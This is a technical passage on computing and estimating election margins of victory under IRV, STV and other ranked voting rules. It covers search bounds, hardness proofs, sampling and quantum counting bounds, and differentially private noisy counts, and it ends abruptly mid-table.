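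This bound is useless at the top of the search, where the reduced election has only one candidate and no ballots need to change for that candidate to win. Blom and colleagues add a second bound that doesn't require a linear program. Suppose candidate e must be eliminated before candidate c. When e is eliminated, e has at least its first-preference votes, and c has at most the ballots that rank c above e. If e's minimum is larger than c's maximum, the number of ballots that must change is at least half the difference, rounded up. The bound can be raised by also excluding from c's maximum any ballots that must still count for another candidate in the chosen ending.

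Their worked example has 60 ballots and four candidates, here called A to D:

| Ballot | A | AC | DAB | CD | BCD | BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 20 | 6 | 15 | 9 | 6 | 4 |

The first-place tallies are 26 for A, 15 for D, 10 for B and 9 for C. C is eliminated first, then B. D beats A by 30 to 26 in the last round, so the last-round margin is 2.

For B to win, A would have to go out before B. But A has 26 first places and only 10 ballots rank B above A, so at least eight ballots would have to change. Since two are known to be enough to change the winner, the search discards all six orders that end with B. At least four ballots would have to change for C to win, so the search also discards the six orders that end with C, leaving only the orders that elect A.

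Among these, the search finds one that requires changing only one ballot. If one BC ballot changes to C, then B has 9 votes and C has 10, so B is eliminated first and all its ballots pass to C. D, now last with 15, is eliminated next, and its ballots pass to A, who beats C by 41 to 19. To find this, the original search evaluates 23 complete or partial orders and solves 20 linear programs, while the improved search evaluates nine orders and solves four programs.

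The changed ballot only decided which of two weaker candidates was eliminated first. It never counted for D, the reported winner, or for A, who replaces D. This is why simple bounds can miss the true margin. Cary's upper bound, for example, is based on how many ballots would have to move in each round from the winner to the candidate being eliminated for the winner to be eliminated instead. The counts for the three rounds are three, seven and two, so the bound is the smallest, 2. Sarwate and colleagues also gave a lower bound that is quick to calculate, and it equalled the exact margin in 18 of the 31 elections they tested.

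Reaching a chosen elimination order is easier if ballots can only be added. *Simpler Than You Think* (2026) gives a greedy method that works through the rounds and adds votes only where the result would otherwise depart from that order. An added ballot can count again in a later round if it lists another candidate below the one eliminated. According to the paper, ballots with no remaining candidates can be treated the same way, since filling in their missing preferences has the same effect as adding new ballots from that round on.

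### Running times

On the 29 American elections, the improved search of Blom and colleagues found every margin in less than six seconds. The original search found 26 of them but failed to finish within 72 hours on the three elections with the most candidates, which were the mayoral races in Oakland in 2014 (17 candidates), San Francisco in 2007 (18) and Minneapolis in 2013 (36). In the New South Wales contests, the improved search took at most 35 milliseconds, while the original took up to six minutes.

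The number of candidates is a poor predictor of how long the improved search takes. The search solved only two linear programs for Minneapolis, which had 36 candidates, because its bounds ruled out nearly every alternative winner immediately. It solved 224 for Aspen's council election, which had 11 candidates. In a collection of 261 other sets of rankings, some with hundreds of candidates, the improved search exceeded a 30-minute limit on ten, while the original search exceeded it on 30. In seven of the improved search's ten failures, its upper and lower bounds on the margin were within nine ballots of each other.

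The calculation is fast enough to cover a whole parliament. In *Computing the Margin of Victory in Preferential Parliamentary Elections*, Blom, Stuckey and Teague (2017) use the margins of individual seats to work out how many votes would have to change to alter the parliamentary outcome. If a party has one candidate in each seat, the way to end its majority by changing the fewest votes is to overturn enough of the seats it won by the smallest margins.

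### Elections that fill several seats

The single transferable vote (STV) extends IRV to several seats. A candidate who reaches a set number of votes, the quota, wins a seat. With 60 ballots and two seats, the usual quota is 21, the smallest whole number that three candidates can't all reach. A winner's surplus, the votes above the quota, passes to the next candidates on the ballots at a reduced value. If no remaining candidate has reached the quota, the one with the fewest votes is eliminated, as under IRV.

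*Towards Computing the Margin of Victory in STV Elections* (Blom, Stuckey and Teague, 2017) uses the same 60 ballots in an example with two seats. A has 26 votes and wins a seat with a surplus of five. Six of A's ballots name C next, so each passes to C with a value of 5/6, which takes C from 9 votes to 14. B is then eliminated with 10 votes, all of which pass to C, who wins the second seat with 24. D, who won the single seat under IRV, does not win a seat.

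The backward search no longer works, because tallies depend on the order in which candidates were elected or eliminated. Suppose that A has won a seat and D has been eliminated, so only B and C remain. If A won the seat first, B has 25 votes and C has 14. If D was eliminated first, D's ballots increased A's surplus before it was transferred, so B has 24.3 votes and C has 14.7. The search therefore has to start from the first round, where there is the least information for ruling out orders. The reduced values of transferred ballots also make the program non-linear, because both the number of ballots and the value of each can vary.

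The search space is larger too. In the 2017 paper, the number of possible outcomes with n candidates and k seats is n! multiplied by the number of ways to choose k winners. For 22 candidates and two seats, that is about 2.6 × 10²³. The method found exact margins only in some small elections. For larger ones, it gave a lower bound, which is still enough to certify a result.

The 2025 paper by Blom and colleagues raises these bounds in two main ways. One is to set narrower limits on the value of a ballot that might have passed through an elected candidate. The earlier method valued each such ballot at 0 when calculating a candidate's lowest possible tally and at 1 when calculating the highest.

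The larger improvement comes from including ballot changes that will be needed later in the count. A partial order that begins exactly like the reported count requires no changes so far, but the outcome can change only if a losing candidate eventually takes a seat from a reported winner. For each possible replacement, the number of ballots changed must be at least half the difference between the winner's lowest possible tally and the loser's highest possible tally. The new bound uses the smallest of these numbers.

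Blom and colleagues tested the method on 230 elections, most of them for Scottish councils, with a limit of three hours each. In Glasgow's Greater Pollok ward in 2022, the lower bound rose from at most 365 ballots to 436, one below the best known upper bound. The six Australian Senate elections, each for two seats, were much harder:

| Election | Candidates | Earlier lower bound | Best 2025 lower bound | Upper bound |
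|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Capital Territory, 2016 | 22 | 42 | 9,147 | 18,835 |
| Australian Capital Territory, 2019 | 17 | 839 | 4,369 | 12,939 |
| Australian Capital Territory, 2022 | 23 | 28 | 57 | 11,078 |
| Northern Territory, 2016 | 19 | 2,946 | 6,845 | 11,244 |
| Northern Territory, 2019 | 18 | 3,033 | 7,156 | 15,890 |
| Northern Territory, 2022 | 17 | 200 | 655 | 11,412 |

These figures use Scotland's rule for transferring surpluses instead of the Australian Senate's, so they are not the margins of the official counts. They still give an idea of how hard the margin is to compute. For the Australian Capital Territory in 2022, the true margin could be anywhere from 57 to 11,078 ballots.

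*Advances in STV Margin Computation* (2026) reports substantially higher lower bounds on the margin for large two-seat Australian elections. According to the paper, audits based on mismatches between paper and electronic ballots need only a lower bound, and a higher one reduces the number of ballots to check.

*Simpler Than You Think* notes that added ballots raise the quota, so a candidate who would have won a seat in some round may now fall short, and the round ends in an elimination instead.

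### Why no fast method works for every election

Xia proved that deciding whether the IRV margin is 1 is NP-complete under any fixed tie-breaking order. The proof is a reduction from the problem of deciding whether adding one ballot to n − 1 existing ballots can make a chosen candidate c win. Bartholdi and Orlin showed in 1991 that this problem is NP-complete, even if at least one existing ballot ranks c first.

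Xia inserts a new candidate d just below c on each of those ballots, then adds n more ballots that rank d first. Candidate d has n of the 2n − 1 first places and wins. A single change can unseat d only by removing one of these first places, which leaves d with n − 1 ballots and everyone else with n. Candidate d still reaches the last round, where the opponent needs all n of the other ballots to win. Only c can get them, because the ballot that ranks c first has d second and so counts for d against anyone else. The changed ballot therefore unseats d exactly when adding it to the original election would make c win.

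Hillebrand and colleagues prove a much stronger limit on approximation than the factor of two that follows from this. For every constant ζ above 0, it is NP-hard to approximate the IRV margin within a factor of n^(1 − ζ), where n is the number of voters. With ζ = 0.1 and a million voters, this factor is about 250,000. The result can hardly be improved, because the margin always lies between 1 and n, so always answering n is off by at most a factor of n.

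Their proof encodes a logic puzzle as an election. The puzzle has variables that can be true or false, and clauses that each list three conditions, such as "x is true" or "y is false". The question is whether some choice of values meets at least one condition in every clause.

In the election, w is the winner and a is the main rival. Each variable has two tied candidates, and the one eliminated first determines the variable's value. A single ballot can break this tie. When the candidate it supports is later eliminated, the ballot transfers to a candidate in the next variable's pair and breaks that tie too. One changed ballot can therefore determine the values of all the variables.

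Each clause also has a block of t ballots that rank the candidates representing its three conditions and then w. If the chosen values satisfy every clause, each block stays with one of those candidates, and candidate a overtakes w by one vote. If a clause is unsatisfied, its t ballots pass to w, and fewer than t/2 changes can't make up for that. The margin is therefore 1 if the puzzle has a solution and at least t/2 if it doesn't. Hillebrand and colleagues choose t so that this gap is almost as large as the electorate. They also use the gap to establish limits on fast methods that add noise for privacy.

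This argument also holds if ballots can be split into fractions. Splitting them makes the maximin margin easy to compute, but it doesn't help with IRV, because the hard part is choosing among the elimination orders.

Both proofs rely on the number of candidates growing. With three candidates, only 4 elimination orders change the winner; with four, 18 do, and with five, 96. A computer can solve the linear or integer program for each order and take the smallest answer. Adding voters makes the numbers in these programs larger but adds no programs or variables, so the margin can be computed in polynomial time for any fixed number of candidates. In the running-time tests, much larger fields were often manageable too, because real tallies usually allow the search to discard most orders early.

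### The IRV error certificate

Hillebrand and colleagues also prove an error certificate for IRV. Suppose an estimated count proceeds round by round, and every score it uses is within η of the true number of ballots for that candidate among those still in the estimated count. If it names the wrong winner, then

M ≤ m² + 2(m − 1)η,

where M is again the true whole-ballot margin.

The second term comes from the errors in each round. The eliminated candidate has the lowest estimated score, so their true score can exceed the lowest true score by at most 2η. Over m − 1 rounds, these excesses add up to at most 2(m − 1)η.

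The proof then removes each excess by changing that many ballots. Each change swaps the candidate due for elimination with the next remaining candidate below them on the ballot. The changed ballots are the ones that reached that candidate latest, so no score in an earlier round falls below that round's original minimum. After these changes, every candidate in the estimated elimination order is last or tied for last when their turn comes.

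The m² term covers the votes needed to break these ties. The proof takes votes from the true winner, w, and gives one to the candidate who should go out first, two to the next, three to the one after that, and so on. Each candidate in turn then has strictly fewer votes than the others, so the candidates go out in the intended order unless w goes out even earlier. This takes at most 1 + 2 + … + m = m(m + 1)/2 votes, which is no more than m². If w has too few first-place votes for this, changing all of w's first-place ballots is enough to make w lose.

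The certificate cannot confirm the winner of the 100-ballot election, because m² is 9 and the margin is only 2. It can be useful in larger elections. San Leandro's District 4 council election in 2012 had five candidates, 28,703 ballots and a margin of 2,332. The bound is 25 + 8η, so the estimated winner is right if every score is within 288 votes of its true value. The 2013 election for mayor of Minneapolis had 36 candidates and a margin of 6,949. The bound there is 1,296 + 70η, which allows an error of only 80 votes in each score, even though the margin is about three times as large as in San Leandro.

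An alternative is to check that the estimated gap in each round is larger than the possible error, as in the last step of the scanner example. This can certify a very close election, but it requires every elimination to be correct. In a race with dozens of candidates, two minor candidates may be almost tied without affecting who wins. The round-by-round check then fails, even if the overall margin is large enough for the margin certificate to work.

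The observed margin can again replace the true one if the observed counts are whole ballots. The scores must then be accurate in the rounds of the true count. Nobody knows which rounds those are, so in practice the error bound must hold for every set of candidates who might remain.

### When the fractional margin is zero

Hillebrand and colleagues give an example to show that a quadratic term is necessary. Its smallest version has four candidates and 24 ballots:

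| Ranking | abxy | baxy | xyab | yabx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballots | 4 | 12 | 4 | 4 |

In a tie for last, a goes out before x, x before y, and y before b. In the first round, a, x and y tie for last with four votes each, so a goes out. Those four ballots pass to b, who wins with 16 of the 24 votes.

But if y were eliminated first, its four ballots would pass to a. If x were eliminated next, its ballots would also pass to a, who would then tie with b at 12 votes each. So a can win through an elimination order in which every eliminated candidate is already tied for last. Slightly wrong estimates can produce this order, and the sum of its excesses is zero.

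With whole ballots, unseating b takes two changes. Only a can come close to beating b head to head, and they tie 12–12, so a single change would have to move a above b on one of the baxy ballots. That ballot would then rank a, x or y first, and in each case a goes out before the last round. Two changes are enough if one baxy ballot becomes abxy and another becomes xaby. Then a and x have five votes each and y has four, so y goes out first. x goes out second, and a beats b by 14 to 10.

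If ballots can be split, the same two changes change the winner with any positive weight. Moving 0.001 of a ballot to abxy and 0.001 to xaby puts a and x just above y, and a wins 12.002 to 11.998. The fractional margin is therefore 0, while the whole-ballot margin is 2.

The difference grows with the number of candidates. In the general example, there are m − 2 candidates like x and y. For a to win, at least about half of them must be eliminated in the reverse of the order that the tie-breaking rule would choose. Each of these must therefore have at least one vote fewer than the next, so the total number of ballot changes grows with the square of the number of these candidates. Hillebrand and colleagues prove that the margin is at least (m − 3)²/64, which is 16 for 35 candidates and 100 for 83.

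If ballots can be split, we can replace the j extra votes that the proof gives the j-th candidate eliminated with εj, for any small ε > 0. Each candidate still has strictly fewer votes than the next. The total weight moved is at most εm(m + 1)/2, which goes to zero with ε. The fractional margin in this example is therefore 0 for every m, even though the whole-ballot margin grows as m².

It can't grow any faster. Moving a weight of W changes every score in every round by at most W. Applying the certificate to weights just above the fractional margin F gives

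M ≤ m² + 2(m − 1)F.

When F is 0, the whole-ballot margin can't exceed m².

Under IRV, a whole-ballot margin of at least 100 doesn't by itself guarantee that estimates containing fractions of a ballot give the correct winner, however small their errors. A margin above m² + 2(m − 1)η does guarantee it, as long as every round score is within η of the truth. Otherwise, the L1 test requires the fractional margin, which the linear programs compute directly.

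## Estimating the counts by sampling or quantum counting

All of these calculations start from a full count, but a pollster sees only a sample. The sample size needed depends on the margin of victory. Bhattacharyya and Dey study how to name the winner with an error probability of at most δ, given a margin of at least εn ballots. Their method draws ℓ ballots at random with replacement and names the winner of that sample under the voting rule. Different proofs may give different sample sizes for this method, but the smallest proven size is enough because the procedure itself is the same.

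Suppose a million people vote in the same proportions as in the 100-ballot election. Candidate a then has 400,000 first places, b has 310,000 and c has 290,000. The fractional margin is 45,000 ballots (ε = 4.5%) under plurality and 10,000 ballots (ε = 1%) under IRV. The sample sizes below are for an error probability of 1%.

### Estimating every count

Multiplying the sampled counts by n/ℓ gives an estimated histogram. Its total is exactly n, so it needs no further rescaling, but its entries are rarely whole numbers. The margin assumption must therefore apply to the fractional margin.

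The general proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error. If ℓ ballots are drawn independently, the chance that a share in the sample differs from the true share by θ or more is at most 2e^(−2ℓθ²). The same bound holds when no ballot can be drawn twice.

Bhattacharyya and Dey require each of the m! counts to be within εn/(2 × m!) of the truth. The L1 error is then at most εn/2, well inside the radius of 2εn within which the winner cannot change. Any one count misses its target with probability at most 2e^(−ℓε²/(2(m!)²)), and the chance that at least one of them misses is at most m! times as large. This is no more than δ if

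ℓ ≥ (2(m!)²/ε²) × ln(2 × m!/δ).

The number of voters doesn't appear in the formula, so a city and a country need the same sample if their margins are the same share of the vote. The number of candidates has a large effect, though. In the million-ballot election, the formula gives about 252,000 draws for plurality and 5.1 million for IRV, which is about five times the number of ballots. Using the whole radius of 2εn, instead of a quarter of it, divides both figures by 16.

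This is still wasteful, because the proof allows for all m! counts having their largest possible error at once. A better proof uses the total variation distance, the largest error in the combined share of any group of rankings. The L1 result guarantees that the sampled winner is right if no group's share is wrong by ε or more. Canonne (2020), in *A short note on learning discrete distributions*, bounds the chance of such an error in a few lines. There are 2^(m!) groups of rankings. For each group, the chance that the sample overstates its share by at least ε is at most e^(−2ℓε²). Understated groups need no separate check, because whenever the sample understates one group, it overstates the remaining rankings by the same amount. Adding up the chances for all the groups gives

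ℓ ≥ (m! × ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2ε²).

That is 2,164 ballots for plurality and 43,821 for IRV. The bound grows with m! instead of (m!)².

No method of estimating the whole histogram can do much better. Waggoner (2014), in *ℓₚ Testing and Learning of Discrete Distributions*, describes it as folklore that on the order of k/ε² samples are necessary and sufficient to learn a distribution over k outcomes to within an L1 distance of ε. Here k is m!. With ten candidates and a margin of 1%, the formula above gives 12.6 billion ballots.

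### Estimating only the scores

Most rules don't need the whole histogram. Under plurality, a fractional margin of εn means that the winner leads every rival by at least 2εn first places. Each sampled ballot raises the winner's lead over a given rival by one, lowers it by one or leaves it unchanged. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that this lead disappears in the sample is at most e^(−2ℓε²). There are m − 1 rivals, so it is enough to sample

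ℓ ≥ ln((m − 1)/δ)/(2ε²)

ballots, which is 1,309 in the million-ballot election.

The bound needn't depend on the number of candidates. *Sampling-Based Winner Prediction in District-Based Elections* (Dey, Kar and Sanyal, 2022) gives a bound of (3/ε²) × ln(2/δ) for plurality with any number of candidates. Extra candidates don't increase the required sample because they share the same votes, and a candidate with few votes has a small sampling error. But the constant is larger. This bound gives 7,850 ballots here, and it requires fewer ballots than the other bound only when there are hundreds of billions of candidates.

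For other rules, the size of the sample depends on how accurate the scores must be:

- Under Borda, changing a ballot that ranks the winner above a rival closes their gap by at least m − 1 points. The gap is therefore at least (m − 1)εn, and the winner is safe if every score is within half of that.
- Under maximin, the gap is at least 2εn, so every pairwise margin must be within εn of the truth.
- Under Copeland, the relative margin can be smaller than the margin of victory by a factor of 2(⌈log₂ m⌉ + 1), so the pairwise margins must be more accurate by a factor of order log m.
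- Under IRV, errors can add up over m − 1 rounds, and every set of candidates who might remain needs its own estimates. There are m × 2^(m − 1) of these.

Bhattacharyya and Dey allow an error of εn/m in each IRV score, which is up to twice as large as it should be. In each round, the eliminated candidate's true score can exceed the lowest true score by twice the error. To keep the total excess over m − 1 rounds within εn, the allowed error must be εn/(2(m − 1)). The smaller error makes the sample up to four times as large but doesn't change how the sample size grows with m.

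The values in the last column of the table come from Hoeffding's inequality with these tolerances, for ten candidates, a margin of 1% and an error probability of 1%.

| Rule | What to estimate | Order of the bound | Ballots, ten candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | First places | log(1/δ)/ε² | 34,000 |
| Borda | Scores | log(m/δ)/ε² | 152,000 |
| Maximin | Pairwise margins | log(m/δ)/ε² | 182,000 |
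| Copeland | Pairwise margins | log³(m/δ)/ε² | 4.6 million |
| IRV | Votes within every set of remaining candidates | m²(m + log(1/δ))/ε² | 22 million |
| Any homogeneous rule | The whole histogram | (m! + log(1/δ))/ε² | 12.6 billion |

With few candidates, the histogram can be the better choice. For IRV with three candidates and a margin of 1%, the bound based on round scores is about 623,000 ballots, compared with 43,821 for the histogram. The round scores give the smaller bound only when there are seven or more candidates.

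All these figures are for the worst-case election with a given margin, and a particular election may need far fewer. In the million-ballot election, the normal approximation suggests that a sample of about 500 ballots is enough to identify the plurality winner with 99% probability. About 8,100 are enough for IRV, where the only likely error is that c overtakes b in the first round. A pollster can't rely on these smaller numbers because calculating them requires the true shares.

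### Why the square of the margin is unavoidable

Every one of these bounds contains 1/ε², so halving the margin quadruples the sample. Liu and colleagues prove that sampling can't avoid this, by treating the sample as a message sent over a noisy line. In a two-candidate race with a margin of εn, each sampled ballot names the true winner with probability ½ + ε. Such a ballot carries less than 4ε² bits of information about who won. Naming the winner with error probability δ takes 1 − H(δ) bits, where H(δ) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability δ. The sample must therefore contain at least

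(1 − H(δ))/(4ε²)

ballots. For a margin of 1% and an error probability of 1%, that is about 2,300.

Bhattacharyya and Dey use a standard statistical result to prove a lower bound of order log(1/δ)/ε², which also grows as the permitted error probability δ shrinks. The bound applies to any rule that is equivalent to majority voting with two candidates, including all five in the table. For plurality, it matches the upper bound up to a constant factor.

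For Borda, maximin and Copeland, the sample size must also grow with log m. To prove this, Bhattacharyya and Dey construct m elections with nearly identical histograms, each with a different winner. A method that always finds the right winner must distinguish all m elections, which takes more information than distinguishing two.

### When nobody knows the margin

A pollster may need to know the margin of victory to choose a sample size, but the margin depends on the votes. One solution is to estimate the margin first. *Estimating the Margin of Victory of an Election using Sampling* (Dey and Narahari, 2018) does this from the sampled scores, without computing the margin of the sample itself.

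Under plurality, Dey and Narahari estimate the margin as half the top candidate's lead over the second. With a sample of (12/ε²) × ln(2/δ) ballots, the estimate is within εn of the true margin with probability at least 1 − δ. They say, as an example, that 3,600 votes give an error of at most 10% of the electorate with 99% probability. For that error, their formula gives about 6,360 votes for 99% probability and about 3,600 for 90%.

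For other rules, the score gap determines the margin only approximately, however large the sample. Under a scoring rule that gives s₁ points for first place and none for last, the gap lies between about s₁ and 2s₁ times the margin. Dey and Narahari estimate the margin by dividing the gap by 1.5s₁, which can be wrong by up to a third of the margin on top of the sampling error. The million-ballot election reaches this maximum under Borda, where b leads a by 210,000 points, so the estimate is 70,000 ballots, while the fractional margin is 52,500.

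The maximin estimate is the maximin gap divided by 3, with the same possible error of a third. The Copeland estimate is much cruder when there are many candidates. Both estimates take polynomial time because they need only the pairwise margins.

Dey and Narahari don't cover IRV, but the histogram bound applies to it. Moving a fraction w of the ballots changes the fractional margin by at most w, so a sample that estimates the histogram with total variation error below 1% also gives the fractional margin to within 1% of the electorate.

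The other way out is to keep sampling until the result is clear. De, Kar and Sanyal (2026), in *Query-efficient winner prediction in district-based elections*, describe this for plurality. The pollster starts with a large permitted error γ, such as ½, and halves it until the lead in the sample is large compared with γ. The observed-margin certificate extends the idea to any homogeneous rule:

1. In round i, set γ = 1/2^i and draw enough ballots for the total variation error to be below γ, except with probability δ/2^i.
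2. Find the winner and the fractional margin of the sample, scaled up to n ballots.
3. If that margin is at least γn, name the winner and stop. Otherwise, go on to the next round.

The error probabilities δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on sum to at most δ, so the chance of naming a wrong winner is at most δ, whatever the true margin. If the errors stay within their bounds, the process stops by the time γ is half the true margin's share of the vote.

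In the million-ballot IRV election, the process would usually stop in round 7, where γ is 1/128, after a total of about 146,000 draws. If the observed margin were unusually low, an eighth round would bring the total to about 615,000. Someone who knew in advance that the margin was 1% would need only 43,821 draws. In an exact tie, the process might never stop, so once a round requires more draws than there are ballots, it makes sense to count every ballot.

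Neither method helps if the sample is biased. Suppose some voters are more likely than others to answer, so the resulting distribution over voters is at total variation distance β from uniform. The bias uses up β of the permitted error and leaves ε − β for random error. Dey and colleagues prove a bound of order log(1/δ)/(ε − β)² for plurality, provided the bias is much smaller than the margin. The histogram bound changes in the same way. With a bias of 0.5%, the IRV sample rises from 43,821 ballots to about 175,000. If the bias could be as large as the margin, no sample size would be enough.

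### Elections decided by districts

In many countries, voters elect a winner in each district, and the party that wins the most districts wins overall. The combined histogram of all the votes therefore does not determine the overall winner.

Suppose three districts have 100 voters each. Candidate a wins two of them by 51 to 49 and loses the third by 90 to 10, so a wins the election with 112 votes against 188 for b. If a's 112 supporters were spread out as 37, 37 and 38, b would win all three districts, but the combined histogram would be the same. A national sample, however large, can't distinguish these two elections unless it also records each voter's district.

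The margin also behaves differently. In the first election, b trails by one district but leads by 76 votes overall. Changing two ballots in one of the close districts would make b the winner, and changing one would be enough if b wins ties.

Dey and colleagues therefore sample in two stages. They draw districts at random, sample voters within each, and name the candidate who wins most of the sampled districts. This works because, if at least εN of the N votes must change to change the winner, the winner's lead among the k districts is of order εk. The method needs on the order of 1/ε² districts and 1/ε² voters in each, so the total is of order 1/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors. The constants are also large. For a margin of 10% and an error probability of 1%, the published sample sizes multiply to about 25 billion votes.

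The same paper proves that such a two-stage method can't avoid the fourth power, even with two candidates and districts of equal size. It also extends the method to other voting rules, including ranked ones. Predicting the overall winner then takes on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² times as many samples as predicting the winner of one district. But when the margin is unknown, the method handles only two candidates, and the bound rises to order 1/ε⁶ if districts can have any population.

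In October 2026, De and colleagues removed these restrictions for plurality. Their algorithm works for any number of candidates, any district populations and an unknown margin. Apart from logarithmic factors in 1/ε and log(1/δ), the number of voters it questions is of order

(1/ε²) × log(m/δ) × log(1/δ).

For a margin of 1%, this reduces a factor of 100 million to 10,000. The algorithm samples voters in rounds and checks after each round whether it has enough answers. It is nearly optimal for a fixed number of candidates, because even a single district with two candidates requires on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² samples. De and colleagues leave district elections under Borda, Copeland and other ranked rules to future work.

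### How quantum counting works

The lower bound of order 1/ε² applies to any method that estimates the counts by drawing ballots at random, but a quantum computer can use the ballots differently.

A quantum computer stores information in qubits. A state of t qubits assigns a number called an amplitude to each of 2^t possible readings, and the probability of a reading is the squared size of its amplitude. If the voters are numbered from 0 upwards, 20 qubits are enough to give each of a million voters a different reading.

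To count the ballots with one ranking, say abc, the computer starts with equal amplitudes for all the readings. It then repeats a step with two parts. The first part flips the sign of the amplitude of every voter who cast abc. The second reflects the whole state about the starting state. Together they rotate the state by the angle

θ = 2 arcsin √(g/2^t),

where g is the number of abc ballots. Repeating the step adds up the rotations, so a small difference in g becomes easier to detect the longer the process runs. The counting circuit uses s further qubits, performs about 2^s steps, and reads off θ/2π as a binary fraction with s digits.

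Liu and colleagues take their error bound from a standard textbook. For any κ above 2^(−s), the fraction is off by 2^(−s) + κ or more with probability at most 1/(2(κ × 2^s − 1)). Setting κ = 3/2^s keeps the error below 4/2^s with probability at least 3/4. Converting the fraction back into ballots multiplies the error by at most π × 2^t, so the count is within about 12.6 × 2^t/2^s ballots of the truth with the same probability. Doubling the number of steps halves this bound, whereas a random sample must be four times as large to halve its error.

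*Distributional property testing in a quantum world* (2019) gives the general result that estimating a probability to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε quantum steps, compared with 1/ε² ordinary samples. Each quantum run succeeds with probability at least 8/π², or about 81%, and taking the median of several runs raises that probability.

### From quantum counts to a winner

The voting algorithm by Liu and colleagues runs a quantum count for each of the m! rankings of m candidates, then applies the voting rule to the estimated histogram. If every count is within M/(2 × m!) ballots of its true value, where M is the margin of victory, the L1 result guarantees the right winner. For n ballots and a fixed number of candidates, this accuracy takes on the order of n/M steps, compared with (n/M)² for sampling.

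To reduce the error probability to δ, Liu and colleagues run the whole procedure about 24 ln(1/δ) times, each with at least a three-quarters chance of being right, and choose the candidate who wins the most runs. The time then grows only with log(1/δ), whereas reducing the error probability to δ in a single run would multiply the time by 1/δ.

Quantum counting has the greatest advantage over sampling for intermediate margins. If M is a fixed share of n, an ordinary sample of fixed size is enough. If M is only a few ballots, both methods take at least about as long as counting every ballot. But if M is √n, quantum counting takes on the order of √n steps, while sampling takes on the order of n.

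Liu and colleagues tested this case with 2^20 voters, or about a million, and a margin of 1,024. In the two-candidate version, all four rules they tested amount to majority voting, and the winner leads by only about 0.2% of the votes. They ran 100,000 trials for each setting:

| Method | Steps or sampled ballots | Correct winner |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum counting | 2^10 = 1,024 | About 90% |
| Sampling | 2^14 = 16,384 | About 60% |
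| Sampling | 2^16 = 65,536 | About 70% |
| Quantum counting | 2^14 = 16,384 | Almost 100% |

By the normal approximation, sampling would need about 430,000 draws to reach a 90% success rate. The quantum method also did much better than its guarantee. To ensure a 75% success rate in this election, the formula in the proof sets s to 18, which means 2^18 steps, 256 times the 2^10 that gave 90%.

More steps didn't always help. In one setting with four candidates and a margin of 256, the success rate was lower with s = 15 than with s = 14. The circuit can output only fractions with s binary digits, and when s increases, the true angle may lie farther from the nearest of these fractions relative to the spacing between them.

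These were simulations on an ordinary desktop computer. The program calculated the probability of each output of the quantum circuit and sampled from that distribution, so the results include no hardware errors. The comparison also equates one quantum step with one sampled ballot and leaves out the number of separate counts, which is 2 with two candidates and 24 with four.

### What the speed-up requires

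The algorithm assumes that the ballots are already in quantum memory, where the computer can query all of them in superposition. Loading a million ballots takes at least a million operations, and an ordinary computer could tally them in the same pass. The speed-up is therefore useful only if the ballots are in quantum memory for some other reason, or if they will be used for many different calculations once loaded.

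A large number of candidates is another obstacle. Each ranking needs its own count, and the counts must be more accurate when there are more rankings, so the guaranteed running time contains a factor of (m!)² before multiplying by the number of counts. In the million-ballot IRV election, the published settings for an error probability of 1% require 2^17 steps for each of six rankings, repeated 111 times. That is about 87 million steps, far more than reading every ballot once would take.

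Counting candidates' scores instead of rankings would reduce this work, as it does for sampling. For plurality, the circuit could mark every voter who ranks a given candidate first, so m counts would replace m!. Separate runs may also be unnecessary, since *Few Quantum Algorithms on Amplitude Distribution* (2022) describes a method by Apeldoorn, multidimensional amplitude estimation, that obtains all the estimates together.

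Liu and colleagues use the margin to choose s, so they face the same circularity as a pollster. The same remedy of increasing s until the observed margin is larger than the possible error should work. They also suggest drawing a small ordinary sample first and skipping the quantum count if one candidate is far ahead.

They leave tests on real quantum computers to future work. *Implementation and Analysis of Quantum Majority Rules under Noisy Conditions* (2025) considers real hardware, but for a different problem. Its voters have probabilities for each ranking instead of fixed ballots. An ordinary computer combines these into a quantum state representing society's preferences, and measuring that state gives the election result. The quantum computer doesn't count the votes, so this doesn't test the speed-up.

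## Counts with noise added for privacy

Election officials sometimes add errors to published counts on purpose, so that the counts don't reveal how individuals voted. North Carolina's board of elections must report results by precinct and voting method, but it must also protect the secret ballot. *The Still Secret Ballot* (Kuriwaki, Lewis and Morse, 2023) reports that the board therefore adds or subtracts an undisclosed random number in some of these results. The board acknowledges that the apparent winner in this breakdown may not be the certified winner. After a low-turnout election in May 2024, the board left only aggregated unofficial results online (North Carolina State Board of Elections, 2024).

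Counts of complete rankings can reveal more than ordinary totals. With ten candidates, a vote buyer can tell each voter to rank the minor candidates in an unusual order, then check whether that ranking appears in the counts.

### Central and local privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one ballot can affect the published result. In its central form, a trusted counter sees all the ballots and publishes a randomised result. Let P and P′ be two profiles that differ in one ballot. A method is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

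Pr[the result from P is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[the result from P′ is in S].

A smaller ε means more privacy. Changing one ballot can multiply the probability of a result by at most e^ε, which is about 1.105 for ε = 0.1 and 2.72 for ε = 1. Changing k ballots can multiply it by at most e^(kε). Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) mention in *Differentially Private Condorcet Voting* that Apple's iOS 10 allowed values of ε up to 14, which permits a factor of about 1.2 million.

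In the local form, voters randomise their own ballots before sending them, so nobody else sees a true ballot. The same inequality applies to each voter's report, with any two rankings in place of P and P′.

No ordinary voting rule is differentially private. *How Private Are Commonly-Used Voting Rules?* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three voters. If they vote a, a and b, a wins; if the first voter switches to b, b wins. The probability that a wins falls from 1 to 0, which violates differential privacy for every ε. Anyone who knows that the other two votes are tied can work out the first voter's choice from the result.

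A private method must therefore give every possible winner some chance in every election, even a unanimous one. Hillebrand and colleagues ask how large the margin of victory must be for the method to name the right winner with probability at least 1 − γ. The examples below use ε = 1 and γ = 1%.

### Noise on every count

The most direct method adds independent random noise to each of the m! counts in the histogram and applies the voting rule to the result. The usual choice is Laplace noise, whose density at x is

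(1/(2b)) × e^(−|x|/b).

The scale b is also the average size of the noise. Changing one ballot moves the histogram by an L1 distance of 2, so it changes the probability density of any noisy histogram by a factor of at most e^(2/b). Setting b = 2/ε makes this factor e^ε, as the definition requires. Each count is then wrong by 2/ε on average, and the expected L1 error is

2 × m!/ε.

| Candidates | Rankings | Average L1 error | L1 error with a 1% chance of being exceeded |
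|---|---|---|---|
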